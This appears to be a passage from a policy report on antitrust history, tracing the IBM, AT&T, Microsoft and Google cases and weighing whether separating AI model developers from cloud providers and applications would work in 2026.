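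IBM in turn gave Control Data the Service Bureau Corporation, its data-processing subsidiary, and promised to stay out of that business for six years. The Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum in Support of Partial Termination* (1995) notes that the government had wanted this divestiture in 1955 but had accepted a separate subsidiary instead. IBM was therefore under structural separation in the strict sense for six years, though only in a side business and because of a competitor's suit. The effect is hard to see. American revenue from processing customers' data grew about 2.8 times between 1970 and 1975 and 3.3 times in the next five years, so the business was growing fast both before and after IBM left. IBM returned to it in 1982.

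Telex's defeat affected the government's case most directly. Courts had been willing to condemn price cuts on evidence that a company meant to hurt a competitor, but the appeals court in the Telex case paid more attention to whether IBM's prices covered its costs. Suppose a disk drive costs IBM $60 to make and a competitor $80. If IBM cuts its price from $100 to $70, a competitor that matches it loses money on every sale, but IBM still makes a profit, so a test based on cost allows the cut. Such a test made the charge about "fighting machines" harder to prove, because a product can earn a low profit without being sold at a loss.

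### Why Baxter dropped the case

William Baxter took over the antitrust division in 1981, when the trial was nearly over. He reviewed the case for six months and dismissed it on 8 January 1982 as "without merit". On the same day he settled the case against AT&T on terms that broke up the telephone company. Nine months earlier he had said of the AT&T case that he would "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases with AT&T and IBM*.

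Baxter told reporters that one could argue IBM had a monopoly, but that the law also required proof that IBM had gained or kept it unlawfully. He thought IBM had won its large share legally, and he called the evidence of unlawful acts since then "very, very weak".

In *AT&T and IBM*, published a week later, the antitrust lawyers Axinn and Stoll gave other reasons for dropping the case. It was costing the government $1 million to $2 million a year, and a victory would probably have led to years of appeals. Baxter admitted that he could not have devised a useful remedy for an industry that had changed so much. The settlement with AT&T would also let that company sell computers in competition with IBM. Feder adds that appeals courts had recently ruled for AT&T and Kodak in private monopoly cases, which weakened the government's position. Baxter's theory about monopolists with regulated prices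 also fitted AT&T much better than IBM, whose prices were not regulated.

Axinn and Stoll objected less to Baxter's decision to drop the case than to how he made it. Both sides had finished presenting their evidence, and only written submissions and closing arguments remained before Judge Edelstein was due to rule. By dropping the case instead of settling it, Baxter also avoided the Tunney Act, which requires public comment and a judge's approval for antitrust settlements. Axinn and Stoll feared that future defendants would learn to delay and hope for a friendlier administration. Their argument was good, since a judgment would have cost little more and would have shown whether IBM had broken the law. Edelstein stressed that the dismissal was not a ruling on any part of the case.

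### The European undertaking

IBM still faced a case in Europe. In December 1980 the European Commission had sent it formal objections over the System/370, the successor to the System/360. The Commission complained that IBM sold its processors with memory built in and withheld interface information, the technical details that let other companies' equipment connect to a machine. IBM answered that early disclosure would help competitors copy its products and so reduce the reward for inventing them.

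IBM and the European Commission settled in August 1984, according to the Commission's *EC Commission and IBM settle antitrust suit* (1984). IBM undertook to supply interface information for new System/370 hardware within 120 days of announcing it or when it became generally available, whichever came first. It also agreed to offer processors with only as much memory as testing required. It could charge a reasonable fee for protected information and did not have to reveal how its products worked internally. The settlement required interoperability without changing IBM's ownership structure.

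The duty seems to have had little effect at first. IBM's chairman, John Opel, said it would not require significant changes, according to *IBM to help others*. Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985) reported that the head of the Commission's computer competition division conceded it might not yet be very useful, and that IBM's Paris office had received no requests for details of its latest machines. But the Commission and IBM extended the arrangement in 1988 and called it an effective way to settle questions about connecting equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

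IBM still supplied about a third of Western Europe's computer hardware, software and services at the time of the extension, according to *IBM to Extend Antitrust Accord With EC Commission Beyond '90*. IBM could therefore open its interfaces and remain the largest supplier, but its share is little evidence of whether the disclosure achieved its purpose of helping makers of compatible equipment.

### How a pending case could change a company

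Wu argues that the American case succeeded without a verdict because it put a "policeman at the elbow" of IBM. The government has to prove exclusionary acts to win a monopoly case, so whatever the company does during the case may become evidence. A company that faces a break-up could lose far more from such evidence than it would gain from one aggressive contract. It therefore gives its lawyers a say in business decisions and avoids exclusive contracts, new bundles and purchases of possible competitors. Smaller companies can then enter markets that it might have closed to them. Wu adds that this works only if the company takes the threat seriously, and he advises governments to ask for a break-up from the beginning. As with software, he claims only that the case sped up change.

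There is good evidence that lawyers became powerful inside IBM. IBM's antitrust guidelines (IBM, 1975) required all professional and managerial staff to read the rules every year and certify that they would follow them, and anyone who broke them could lose their job. The general counsel wrote that IBM had had such guidelines for many years, so they do not by themselves show that IBM was responding to the case. But Wu also cites the journalist Paul Carroll, who found that lawyers decided what people could say at meetings. Staff could not discuss IBM's market share except in terms too broad to mean anything, and developers could not buy a competitor's machine to study it. The rule about market share made sense for a defendant, since a memo putting IBM's share of mainframe sales at 70% would have damaged its claim that the market was all of data processing.

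The government was only one source of this pressure. Telex's $260 million award stood for more than a year, and other companies were also suing for damages. The evidence of caution therefore reflects the combined effect of all the litigation, and it is hard to say how much the government's case contributed.

Caution could also harm customers. The antitrust scholar William Kovacic, whom Wu quotes in support, thinks the case led IBM to "pull its competitive punches". Levy and Welzer argue that it led IBM to raise its prices. A company normally holds its price down partly to keep customers for later years. If a higher price would bring in 10 more this year but cost 15 in lost business next year, the company would leave its price alone. If there is an even chance that a court will take next year's business away, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and raising the price becomes profitable. Higher prices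 would also reduce IBM's market share, which would make it look less like a monopolist.

Levy and Welzer support this with three studies that compared IBM's mainframe prices with its competitors', after allowing for differences in quality. IBM charged 30% to 40% more in 1967. Two estimates of the difference for 1971 were 30% to 35% and 10% to 20%. From 1981 to 1983, when IBM expected to win the case, it charged about 20% less. Its share of data-processing revenue fell from 50% to 37% between 1968 and 1972, and recovered slightly after 1979.

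The price evidence does not show that the case raised prices. The earliest estimate is for 1967, the year the government's investigation began, so no estimate predates the investigation, and neither estimate for 1971 is higher than the one for 1967. The later discounts may be partly due to competition from manufacturers of compatible mainframes, which appeared in the 1970s. IBM's competitors in disk and tape drives were accusing it of charging too little. Those price cuts are also a problem for Wu's argument, because IBM made them while the government's case was pending.

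### The IBM personal computer

Wu's boldest claim concerns the personal computer, which IBM introduced on 12 August 1981. IBM usually made its own components, but for this machine it used a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and sold a printer made by Epson. Of the main parts, IBM made only the keyboard, the screen, the main circuit board and the BIOS, a small built-in program that lets the operating system control the hardware. Microsoft's agreement with IBM allowed it to sell the operating system to other manufacturers.

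Haste can explain most of the IBM PC's design. Apple and others were already selling small computers, and Bill Lowe, the project's first head, believed that IBM's usual methods would take four years and 300 people. He promised a machine within a year, which meant buying parts that already existed. Wu accepts that speed was the main reason. According to Picker, Lowe later suggested that the government's case had also made an open design attractive.

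The case may have mattered more through its effect on how IBM was organised. In the late 1970s IBM set up independent units, partly to encourage new ideas and partly so that they could survive a break-up. One of them, in Boca Raton, Florida, built IBM's personal computer. A team inside the mainframe business might have found it harder to bypass IBM's own suppliers. But Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive whom Stapp quotes, thinks that IBM entered the personal computer market because it was losing in minicomputers, and that the project's success was largely a fluke.

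Haste does not explain why the licence was non-exclusive, since an exclusive contract would not have taken longer to sign. Wu relies on studies by Joseph Porac, who found that IBM did not want to appear to control small suppliers, and by Charles Ferguson and Charles Morris, who say it feared lawsuits from software writers if it owned the operating system. Porac also found a practical reason, IBM's bad experiences developing and maintaining such software itself.

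Bill Gates described the deal differently in a 1994 interview that Stapp quotes. He said Microsoft charged IBM a low fixed fee with no royalty on each machine, but insisted on keeping the right to license the system to others. Gates expected other companies to copy the IBM machine and pay Microsoft royalties. Microsoft would therefore presumably have wanted much more money for an exclusive licence.

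IBM could easily have paid more, so the low fee fully explains the non-exclusive licence only if IBM thought exclusivity was worth little, as it probably did. According to Wu, IBM expected its copyright in the BIOS to stop other companies from making fully compatible machines, in which case it hardly mattered who else could buy the operating system. That protection disappeared when Compaq and others wrote their own versions of the BIOS without looking at IBM's code. Wu also reports that IBM offered to buy a competing operating system, CP/M, which it is unlikely to have done if its lawyers were afraid to own one. Legal caution may have made IBM more willing to accept Microsoft's terms, but a mistaken belief about copyright explains the licence better.

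IBM's later decision not to buy a stake in Microsoft is stronger evidence of caution. Gates offered it 10% of the company in 1986, and Carroll reports Lowe's explanation that IBM did not want to seem to dominate the personal computer market too thoroughly. The government had dropped its case four years earlier, so the fear must have outlasted the case. It did not stop IBM from buying companies in other fields. In 1984 IBM agreed to buy ROLM, a telephone equipment maker, and the Department of Justice allowed the purchase on condition that IBM sell ROLM's military computer division.

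### Where the market power went

IBM's name persuaded businesses to take personal computers seriously, and its design became the standard. Picker points out that a court order keeping IBM out of new computer markets would have prevented this. Wu thinks that independent makers of software and disk drives would have had fewer opportunities if Apple's more closed Macintosh had become the standard business computer.

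Once other manufacturers could copy the machine, customers had little reason to pay more for IBM's. They still needed an operating system that ran the same programs, and nearly all of them got it from Microsoft. More users attracted more programs, which attracted more users. Microsoft built Windows on this base, and Windows became dominant after its third version appeared in 1990. Intel gained in the same way from supplying the processor. IBM's earnings before tax fell from more than $10 billion in 1990 to $121 million in 1991, and it lost about $9 billion in each of the next two years.

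The case may therefore have helped to loosen IBM's hold on computing, but Microsoft soon controlled the operating system that almost every personal computer needed, and by the mid-1990s it could put pressure on IBM. According to the court findings in the later Microsoft case, reprinted by HackerNoon, Microsoft offered IBM discounts on Windows 95 worth $40 million to $48 million a year. In return, IBM would have had to use Windows 95 itself and install it on at least half of its personal computers soon after release. In practice, this would have meant giving up its own operating system, OS/2.

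## Break-ups that courts ordered, reversed or refused: AT&T, Microsoft and Google

IBM kept its computer and software businesses together, so its history cannot show what happens when a company is forced to give up a business. Three other cases come closer. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, gave up its local networks in 1984. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split, but an appeals court set the order aside a year later. Two judges have since found that Google held illegal monopolies, and both declined to break it up.

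### Two remedies for one telephone company

In the 1970s the Bell System (AT&T and its subsidiaries) was the largest private employer in the United States, with about a million workers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, put its share at more than 85% of local telephone service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment. The local networks mattered most because companies that made telephones or carried long-distance calls could reach customers only through them, and Bell competed with both kinds of company.

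The government sued Bell twice. In 1949 it asked a court to separate Western Electric, Bell's equipment maker, from the company, but it settled in January 1956, the same month IBM accepted its own decree. Bell kept Western Electric but agreed to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents without charge and to stay within the regulated telephone business, which is why the FCC later considered it barred from computing.

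Competitors kept complaining, and in 1974 the government sued again. It alleged that Bell's local companies refused to connect other firms' equipment and long-distance calls, and bought most of their own equipment from Western Electric. Baxter, who thought regulated monopolists had a special motive to shut out competitors, insisted on a break-up. AT&T agreed to it in January 1982 and completed it on 1 January 1984.

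Under the 1982 decree, AT&T spun off its local networks as seven regional companies, known as the Baby Bells. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and gained the right to sell computers. The regional companies had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms, and could not make telephone equipment, sell long-distance service or offer information services. Without these bans, a regional company could have built its own equipment business and would then have had the same reason to favour that business as the old Bell System had.

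In 1991 the courts let the regional companies into information services, and in 1996 Congress replaced the rest of the decree with conditions for entering the other businesses the decree had barred. In 2005 one of the seven regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

### Invention after the AT&T decrees

The regional companies soon used their independence to buy more of their equipment from other suppliers. Western Electric's share of the equipment bought by Bell's local companies fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Over roughly the same years, the number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403.

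Watzinger and Schnitzer used patents filed by inventors living in the United States to measure whether the break-up also led to more invention. Telephone patents might have increased anyway in the 1980s, so they compared the technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. If patents in Bell's fields had risen from 100 to 130 a year while patents in the comparison fields rose from 100 to 110, they would attribute the extra 20 to the break-up.

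The estimated rise in patenting is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. That is 1,065 additional patents a year between 1982 and 1990, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors. The period begins with the settlement, two years before the split took effect, so the estimate includes anything companies did in anticipation of the split.

People worried at the time that the break-up would harm Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated what Bell would have done without the break-up from a weighted mix of other companies whose patenting had followed a similar path. Bell's patents fell by about 107 a year, or 24%, but the number of important ones did not. Other companies' patents rose by roughly ten times as much as Bell's fell.

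The variety of inventions also grew. The Patent Office sorts patents into narrow technology subgroups, such as loop networks and star networks within data switching networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted the subgroups in which anyone filed a patent in a given year, and in telephone technologies the count rose 8.9% relative to the comparison fields. The wording of new patents also became less like that of earlier ones. Watzinger and Schnitzer repeated the patent analysis for Standard Oil, which the government broke up in 1911 after it had used its control of oil transport against other refiners. Patents in oil technologies rose by about 15% relative to comparison fields.

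Patents are a noisy measure because a company may patent more without inventing more. But research spending in the telephone industry also jumped after the break-up, and the researchers found that changes in patent law and regulation were unlikely to explain the increase. A more serious limit is that the 1982 decree changed ownership and imposed duties of equal treatment at the same time. The 19% is an estimate for the whole decree, so it can't show how much separate ownership contributed.

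The 1956 decree helps a little with this problem, because it opened Bell's technology without changing its ownership. In an earlier paper, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Watzinger, Schnitzer and two co-authors found that other inventors built more on Bell's patents once they were free, and that young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. But free patents made no measurable difference in telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors off its network.

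Together, the two studies are the best evidence that separation can achieve something a milder remedy can't. Before 1984, the FCC had also spent decades on conduct rules for Bell, with little success. However, Bell's competitors had no alternative to its local networks, while an AI developer can rent compute from several companies, so separating AI developers from compute providers would probably achieve less.

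### Microsoft's split

The Microsoft case is closer to a separation of AI models from applications, because it concerned a platform and the programs that run on it. The government sued in 1998 over Microsoft's treatment of two products, Netscape's Navigator browser and the Java programming technology. Both let a developer write one program that would run on many operating systems. If enough developers had done so, customers would have had less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft closed off the main channels through which Navigator and Java could reach users.

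In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with its applications, including Office. The Windows company would have kept its monopoly. The government hoped that the applications company, with no Windows profits to protect, would adapt Office to competing operating systems and so weaken that monopoly.

The appeals court in Washington, sitting with all its available judges, agreed in June 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law to maintain its monopoly, but it overturned the order to split the company. Jackson had not heard evidence on remedies or adequately explained the order. He had also talked privately to reporters about the case, so the court removed him from it.

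In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Google, Judge Amit Mehta analysed the Microsoft ruling at length because it still governs break-ups in that court. A judge may infer that a company's conduct harmed competition, and so find the company liable, if the conduct "reasonably appears capable" of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly. The same inference supports an order to stop the conduct, but a break-up requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly.

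The standard is higher because a break-up is meant to end a monopoly, and a company may owe most of its monopoly to having the best product. Suppose a firm has 90% of a market and would have had 85% without its illegal contracts. Splitting it would mostly undo success that it earned. If it would have had only 50%, the contracts account for much of its power and the case for a split is much stronger. In practice nobody can calculate what the firm's share would have been, so judges have to weigh the causes without numbers.

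The Justice Department dropped its request to break up Microsoft in September 2001 and settled two months later. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers install competing programs without punishing them, and to disclose the interfaces that other companies' programs used to work with Windows. Some states wanted more, including an order that Microsoft distribute Java. The new judge refused, calling the Java proposal "market engineering" in favour of one competitor, and the appeals court upheld the settlement terms in 2004.

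### More innovation and less profit

*Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform* (Thatchenkery and Katila, 2022) examines how the Microsoft case affected other companies that sold enterprise infrastructure software, which businesses use to run their computer systems and networks. Microsoft sold such programs as well as the platform they ran on, and its share was large in some of these markets and small in others. If its conduct had been holding competitors back, the case should have made the most difference where its share was large.

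Innovation did rise most in those markets, particularly among firms with small market shares. But profits fell, and the small firms that increased their innovation most also lost the most money. The number of new firms did not rise, so the extra innovation came from existing companies. After IBM's unbundling, by contrast, many new software vendors appeared.

Thatchenkery and Katila suggest that Microsoft had helped its competitors by drawing customers to the market, keeping products compatible and perhaps steering developers away from copying one another. Once it had less power, many firms began competing with one another without those advantages. Lower profits may also mean that firms cut their prices to win customers. That would have been good for buyers, but small firms cannot pay for research for long while losing money.

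The collapse of technology shares that began in 2000 complicates these results. The comparison removes its effect only if the crash hit markets where Microsoft was strong about as hard as markets where it was weak. The study also concerns a lawsuit and a conduct settlement, so it cannot show what the break-up Jackson ordered would have done. It does suggest that a remedy can increase innovation among the firms that depend on a platform without making them secure.

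### Google's search monopoly

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for these defaults in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts had illegally maintained Google's monopoly. Close to 90% of American searches went through Google, and 6% through Microsoft's Bing.

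Google's contracts worked partly by keeping data from other search engines. A search engine improves by recording what people ask and which results they choose. More users mean better results, which attract more users and advertising, and the advertising income pays for more default placements.

The government asked for much more than an end to the contracts. Mehta ruled on its main requests in September 2025 and issued the final judgment in December.

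| Request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | Granted for Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, with a one-year limit on default placements that Google pays for by sharing revenue |
| Share search data with competitors | Granted for fewer kinds of data |
| Sell search results and search advertising to competitors | Granted, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
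| Stop paying for default placement | Refused for now |
| Sell Chrome | Refused |
| Sell the Android operating system if competition has not improved after five years | Refused |
| Report AI investments to the government | Refused |
| Stop favouring its own products | Refused |

Mehta's refusal to order the sale of Chrome shows how the Microsoft test works. He accepted that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly. But Google had also built the best search engine, invested steadily and earned a strong brand. After two trials, he could not find that its dominance was "sufficiently attributable" to illegal conduct. Google argued that any remedy beyond a ban on the contracts required proof that it would have lost its monopoly without the contracts. Mehta rejected this because nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed over a decade without them, and even Google's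 expert did not claim to.

Google's lawful and unlawful advantages were hard to separate. Mehta acknowledged that the contracts had brought Google data and revenue that helped it build a better product. Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, whose antitrust treatise supplied the wording of the test, think courts should resolve reasonable doubts about remedies against the monopolist. But in practice, the requirement of a clearer connection gave Google the benefit of the doubt on a break-up. Any company with a good product can make a similar argument.

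Forcing Google to sell Chrome would also have been a poor fit for the offence. The illegal contracts were with companies such as Apple and Samsung and did not concern Google's ownership of Chrome. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, while the case was about the American market. Chrome relies on Google's systems for signing in, storing data and security, and Mehta doubted that a buyer could recreate them. The government's own economist estimated that a sale would move only about 7% of the market to competitors.

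The same economist estimated that a ban on payments could move up to 31%, but Mehta found the estimate too speculative. Mehta worried that a ban might help Google. An Apple executive testified that Apple would still choose Google because it was the best search engine. Google would then keep the traffic and save the money it paid Apple, about $20 billion in 2022. Smaller companies such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, could lose much of their income.

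### How AI entered the search case

No witness at the 2023 trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. The first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing made them a central issue, and Mehta wrote that the hearing was as much about keeping Google's dominance from spreading to AI as about search. He therefore applied the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app and let some AI companies qualify for Google's search data.

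AI also persuaded him to avoid severe remedies, although it had led him to widen the mild ones. Google's new competitors had enough money to bid for default placements, so he thought the market might open up without harsher measures. He also did not want to handicap Google in a field where it faced strong competition.

The search case also included the American government's most direct attempt to separate a large technology company from AI developers through the courts. In November 2024 the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that this would make it harder for it to raise money. In March 2025 the government dropped that proposal because it feared unintended effects on the industry, and asked only for advance notice of new AI investments. Mehta refused this too, since the investments were unrelated to the illegal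 contracts.

Both sides have appealed. Google argues that its contracts were not truly exclusive and that Mehta had no basis for making it share data, including with AI companies. In its cross-appeal, set out in the Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the government asks only for the ban on payments and does not try to revive the sale of Chrome. It argues that a judge must first decide which remedies would restore competition, and may consider hardship to other companies only when choosing among those. It also warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress the threat from AI before the courts act again. According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

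### Google's advertising exchange

The second Google case concerned a chain of products much like the layers of the AI stack. When someone opens a recipe website, Google's publisher server, DFP, decides which advertisement to show. It collects bids through exchanges, including Google's own, AdX. Many of the bids come from advertisers who use AdWords, another Google tool. Google therefore worked for both the seller and the buyer and also ran the auction.

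In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its publisher ad server, DFP, to its ad exchange, AdX, and had monopolised both markets. Google had also written auction rules that favoured itself. One of them, "Last Look", let AdX see the best competing bid before making its own.

The government asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and give up DFP. Its lawyers argued that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reported. Google replied that a break-up would endanger a system that handles 55 million requests a second.

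Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale in the Google ad tech case in September 2026, calling it "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026) describes and criticizes her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. Brinkema thought a split would be too complex and that conduct rules would do the same job. The government had not found a committed buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business. She also held that courts do not break up companies to ensure they have no motive to offend again.

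This last reason conflicts with the usual case for structural separation, and the government had offered evidence that conduct rules would not restrain Google. When customers' complaints made Google drop old tactics, it had adopted new ones, and it had violated remedies that foreign authorities imposed for the same practices. Montoya thinks Brinkema gave this history too little weight. It is hard to see what evidence about a company's motives would justify separation if a record of evading rules does not.

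AI counted only in Google's favour here. Brinkema accepted that it had changed advertising technology less than search, but she thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. Baxter had admitted a similar difficulty when he dropped the IBM case. The argument has some force because remedies take years, but it could apply to almost any technology company in a period of rapid change, including one using the change to extend its power.

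The order requires Google to connect DFP and AdX to competing products, share auction data with them and stop steering AdWords bids to its own exchange. It lasts six years, though the government had asked for fifteen, and a monitor will check compliance. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) lists several concessions that Google's executives offered while the court was considering a break-up, some on the witness stand. The government naturally wants credit for these concessions, but they fit Wu's view that the threat of a break-up can change a company even if it is never broken up.

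The European Commission saw the same conduct differently. It fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 and took the view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, as Constantin (2026) points out in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*. Google was appealing in the American case by October, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

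### What a lawsuit can separate

All three recent attempts by American enforcers to break up a large technology company have failed, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The third defendant was Meta. The Federal Trade Commission wanted it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but a judge ruled in November 2025 that the agency had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. AT&T, the only monopolist the government has broken up under Section 2 of the Sherman Act in the past century, agreed to its split, so no court had to decide whether the evidence justified it.

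The Supreme Court held in 1948, in a case against the Hollywood studios, that a judge may order the sale of lawfully acquired property if its owners used it in an illegal scheme. The big studios had to give up their cinemas. A judge may also revisit a remedy later. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because ten years of conduct rules had not restored competition. If the Google remedies fail in the same way, the case for a sale would be stronger.

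Courts are most willing to undo purchases, and the closest precedent for the AI industry may be the case against du Pont, a chemical company that owned about 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that the shareholding was illegal, and in 1961 that du Pont had to sell all of it. The government had sued under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which covers acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition and does not require proof of a monopoly.

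Amazon and Google are also suppliers that own shares in a customer, Anthropic. Enforcers could challenge these stakes in the same way, though they would have to show probable harm to competition, and the shares are non-voting. Amazon's Nova models and Google's TPU chips would be much harder to separate from the cloud, because the companies developed them themselves. The government would have to prove a monopoly, illegal conduct and a clear connection between the two. Acquired businesses are not always easier to separate. Google acquired DFP and AdX when it bought DoubleClick in 2008, but Brinkema found that the government had not shown the purchase to be anticompetitive, so she treated the case as one about conduct.

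A monopolization case against most AI companies would fail at the first step, which is proving monopoly power. The leading seller of model access has about 40% of business spending on it, well below the level at which American courts normally find a monopoly. Nvidia's share of training chips is high enough, but the government would still have to show that Nvidia kept it by illegal means. The legal test also does not include how powerful a company's AI systems are.

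## How far the computer industry of 1969 resembles AI in 2026

Courts are unlikely to split AI companies under present law, so advocates of separation have to persuade legislators, and IBM is one of their main examples. The IBM case is relevant to AI only to the extent that the two industries share the features that made unbundling matter.

| Feature | Computers around 1969 | AI in late 2026 | Which way it cuts |
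|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | One dominant maker | Three leading model developers, one dominant chip designer | Against separating models, less clearly for chips |
| Upper layer | Few independent products, competing with free ones | Many independent applications | Against |
| Cost of entry | Low for software, high for computers | Low for applications, very high for models | Against, where cloud companies finance the entrants |
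| Switching | Customers had to rewrite their programs | Customers change a setting and test the result | Against, except where the application itself is hard to replace |
| Control of access | The machine stood in the customer's building | The developer runs the model and can cut a customer off | For |
| Pace | A machine family sold for years | New versions every few weeks | Against lawsuits, less so against a law |
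| Copying | Competitors had to design a compatible machine | Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model | Against, for open models |

### One supplier or three

Showalter and Edelson put IBM's share of mainframes at more than 80%. No model developer has a share that large, and investors' surveys differ on which one leads. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in 2025 with 40% of business spending on model access. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gives OpenAI about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Its survey covered 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. It therefore leaves out the start-ups that build coding tools, many of which use Claude.

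The same three companies lead both surveys. CCIA's *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), from an industry association that opposes early intervention, counts at least 94 companies that have developed more than 250 large general-purpose models since 2018. The count gives a small specialised model the same weight as a frontier model, so it overstates the choice for a company that needs the strongest model.

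The cost of entry keeps the group of leading AI companies small. ADR wrote its first product after a customer declined to spend $25,000 on it. By contrast, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026) lists funding rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $65 billion for Anthropic in May. Even Apple chose to use Google's models rather than build its own. A law that kept cloud companies out of model development would not lower this cost, and it would remove some of the entrants' main investors. Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of Anthropic's May round.

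### Developers that compete with their customers

In 1969 independent firms earned at most $25 million from software products. At the end of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that more than half of business spending on AI went to applications, and counted at least ten AI products with annual revenue above $1 billion and 50 above $100 million. Some of the largest are the developers' own API services, so the count overstates the independents' success. But AI already has a market in independent products, the kind of market that IBM's unbundling is famous for helping to create.

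The danger in AI is that developers will take over that market. They need the income, whereas IBM gave programs away because they helped it lease machines. Peterson estimates the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic would need from model access and subscriptions to justify their valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. If investors want 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion a year after ten years, and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, the figures fall to $347 billion and $386 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The estimates depend heavily on the assumptions, but even the lower ones give developers a strong reason to look for new things to sell.

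AI model developers first competed with their own customers in coding. Cursor built its coding tool largely on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a competing tool. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal shares and together hold more than 70% of the market.

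Early in 2026 Anthropic released a tool that reviews contracts for in-house lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) called it a warning to vendors whose product is little more than a wrapper around someone else's model. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the release set off a worldwide sell-off that cut the market value of software and services companies, including some of Anthropic's partners, by $830 billion over six trading days. An Anthropic executive replied that Claude was not "trying to own every workflow".

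Anthropic has since added ten agents for banking and back-office work, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic's new finance agents could put some software firms out of business*. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes them as templates that combine instructions, access to a firm's data and extra Claude models for particular steps. Customers can install them as plugins in Anthropic tools they already use. In that respect they are more like IBM's old program library than a separate product. About 40% of Anthropic's 50 largest customers are financial institutions, so it is offering these agents to buyers that independent vendors also want. Brookings thinks the fall in share prices was probably an overreaction, because most law firms and banks will still want an outside vendor to check software they depend on.

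Anthropic's contract terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service" without approval. Brookings says all the big developers have policies that let them disconnect competing applications, but the terms it quotes from Google and OpenAI forbid only the development of competing models. Few actual refusals are on record. Besides Windsurf, Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, after OpenAI had used Claude in testing GPT-5, and xAI in January 2026. OpenAI and xAI were rival model developers, and Windsurf was reportedly about to be acquired by one.

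Even so, an application company depends on its supplier more directly than IBM's customers did. A mainframe in the customer's building kept running during a dispute with IBM, whereas a model developer processes every request and can cut off service immediately. Brookings expects that refusing to supply a company will fail for now because the company can switch to another developer, but it notes that all three leading developers are moving into the same business applications and could all refuse.

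### How easily customers switch

Programs written for the System/360 would not run on other makers' incompatible machines, which kept customers with IBM. An AI application mostly sends ordinary text over the internet, and any model can process it.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to most developers' models, a buyer can switch models by changing one string in its code. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked every model version sold there from 2024 to 2026. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer versions from other developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share, and later versions from the same developer took between a tenth and a third.

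A typical version lost market share, but its revenue barely fell because the market grew so fast. The lost share could therefore have come entirely from new applications choosing newer models. Zhang and colleagues checked usage data from 277 applications and found that the applications themselves were replacing old versions. Buyers had to test a new model on their own work before switching, and half of the adjustment took about five and a half weeks.

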